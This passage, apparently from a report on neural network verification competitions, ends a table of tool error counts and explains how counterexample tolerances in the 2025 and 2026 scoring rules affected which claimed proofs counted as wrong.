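| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

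Many of these errors have causes other than rounding. Agate's team blamed a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs from samples, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs.

The two columns for 2025 differ because Kaulen and colleagues scored the same answers twice. The second time, they accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to 10⁻⁶. This turned 433 claimed proofs into wrong answers, although some of those properties may hold exactly as stated.

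The 2026 rules avoid this problem. Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof. The organizers computed the outputs with one fixed software version, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could still fail on another system.

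These counts can also miss false proofs, since the organizers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this: SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, and SAT ReLU builds its networks from logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. In the longer term, the organizers want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.
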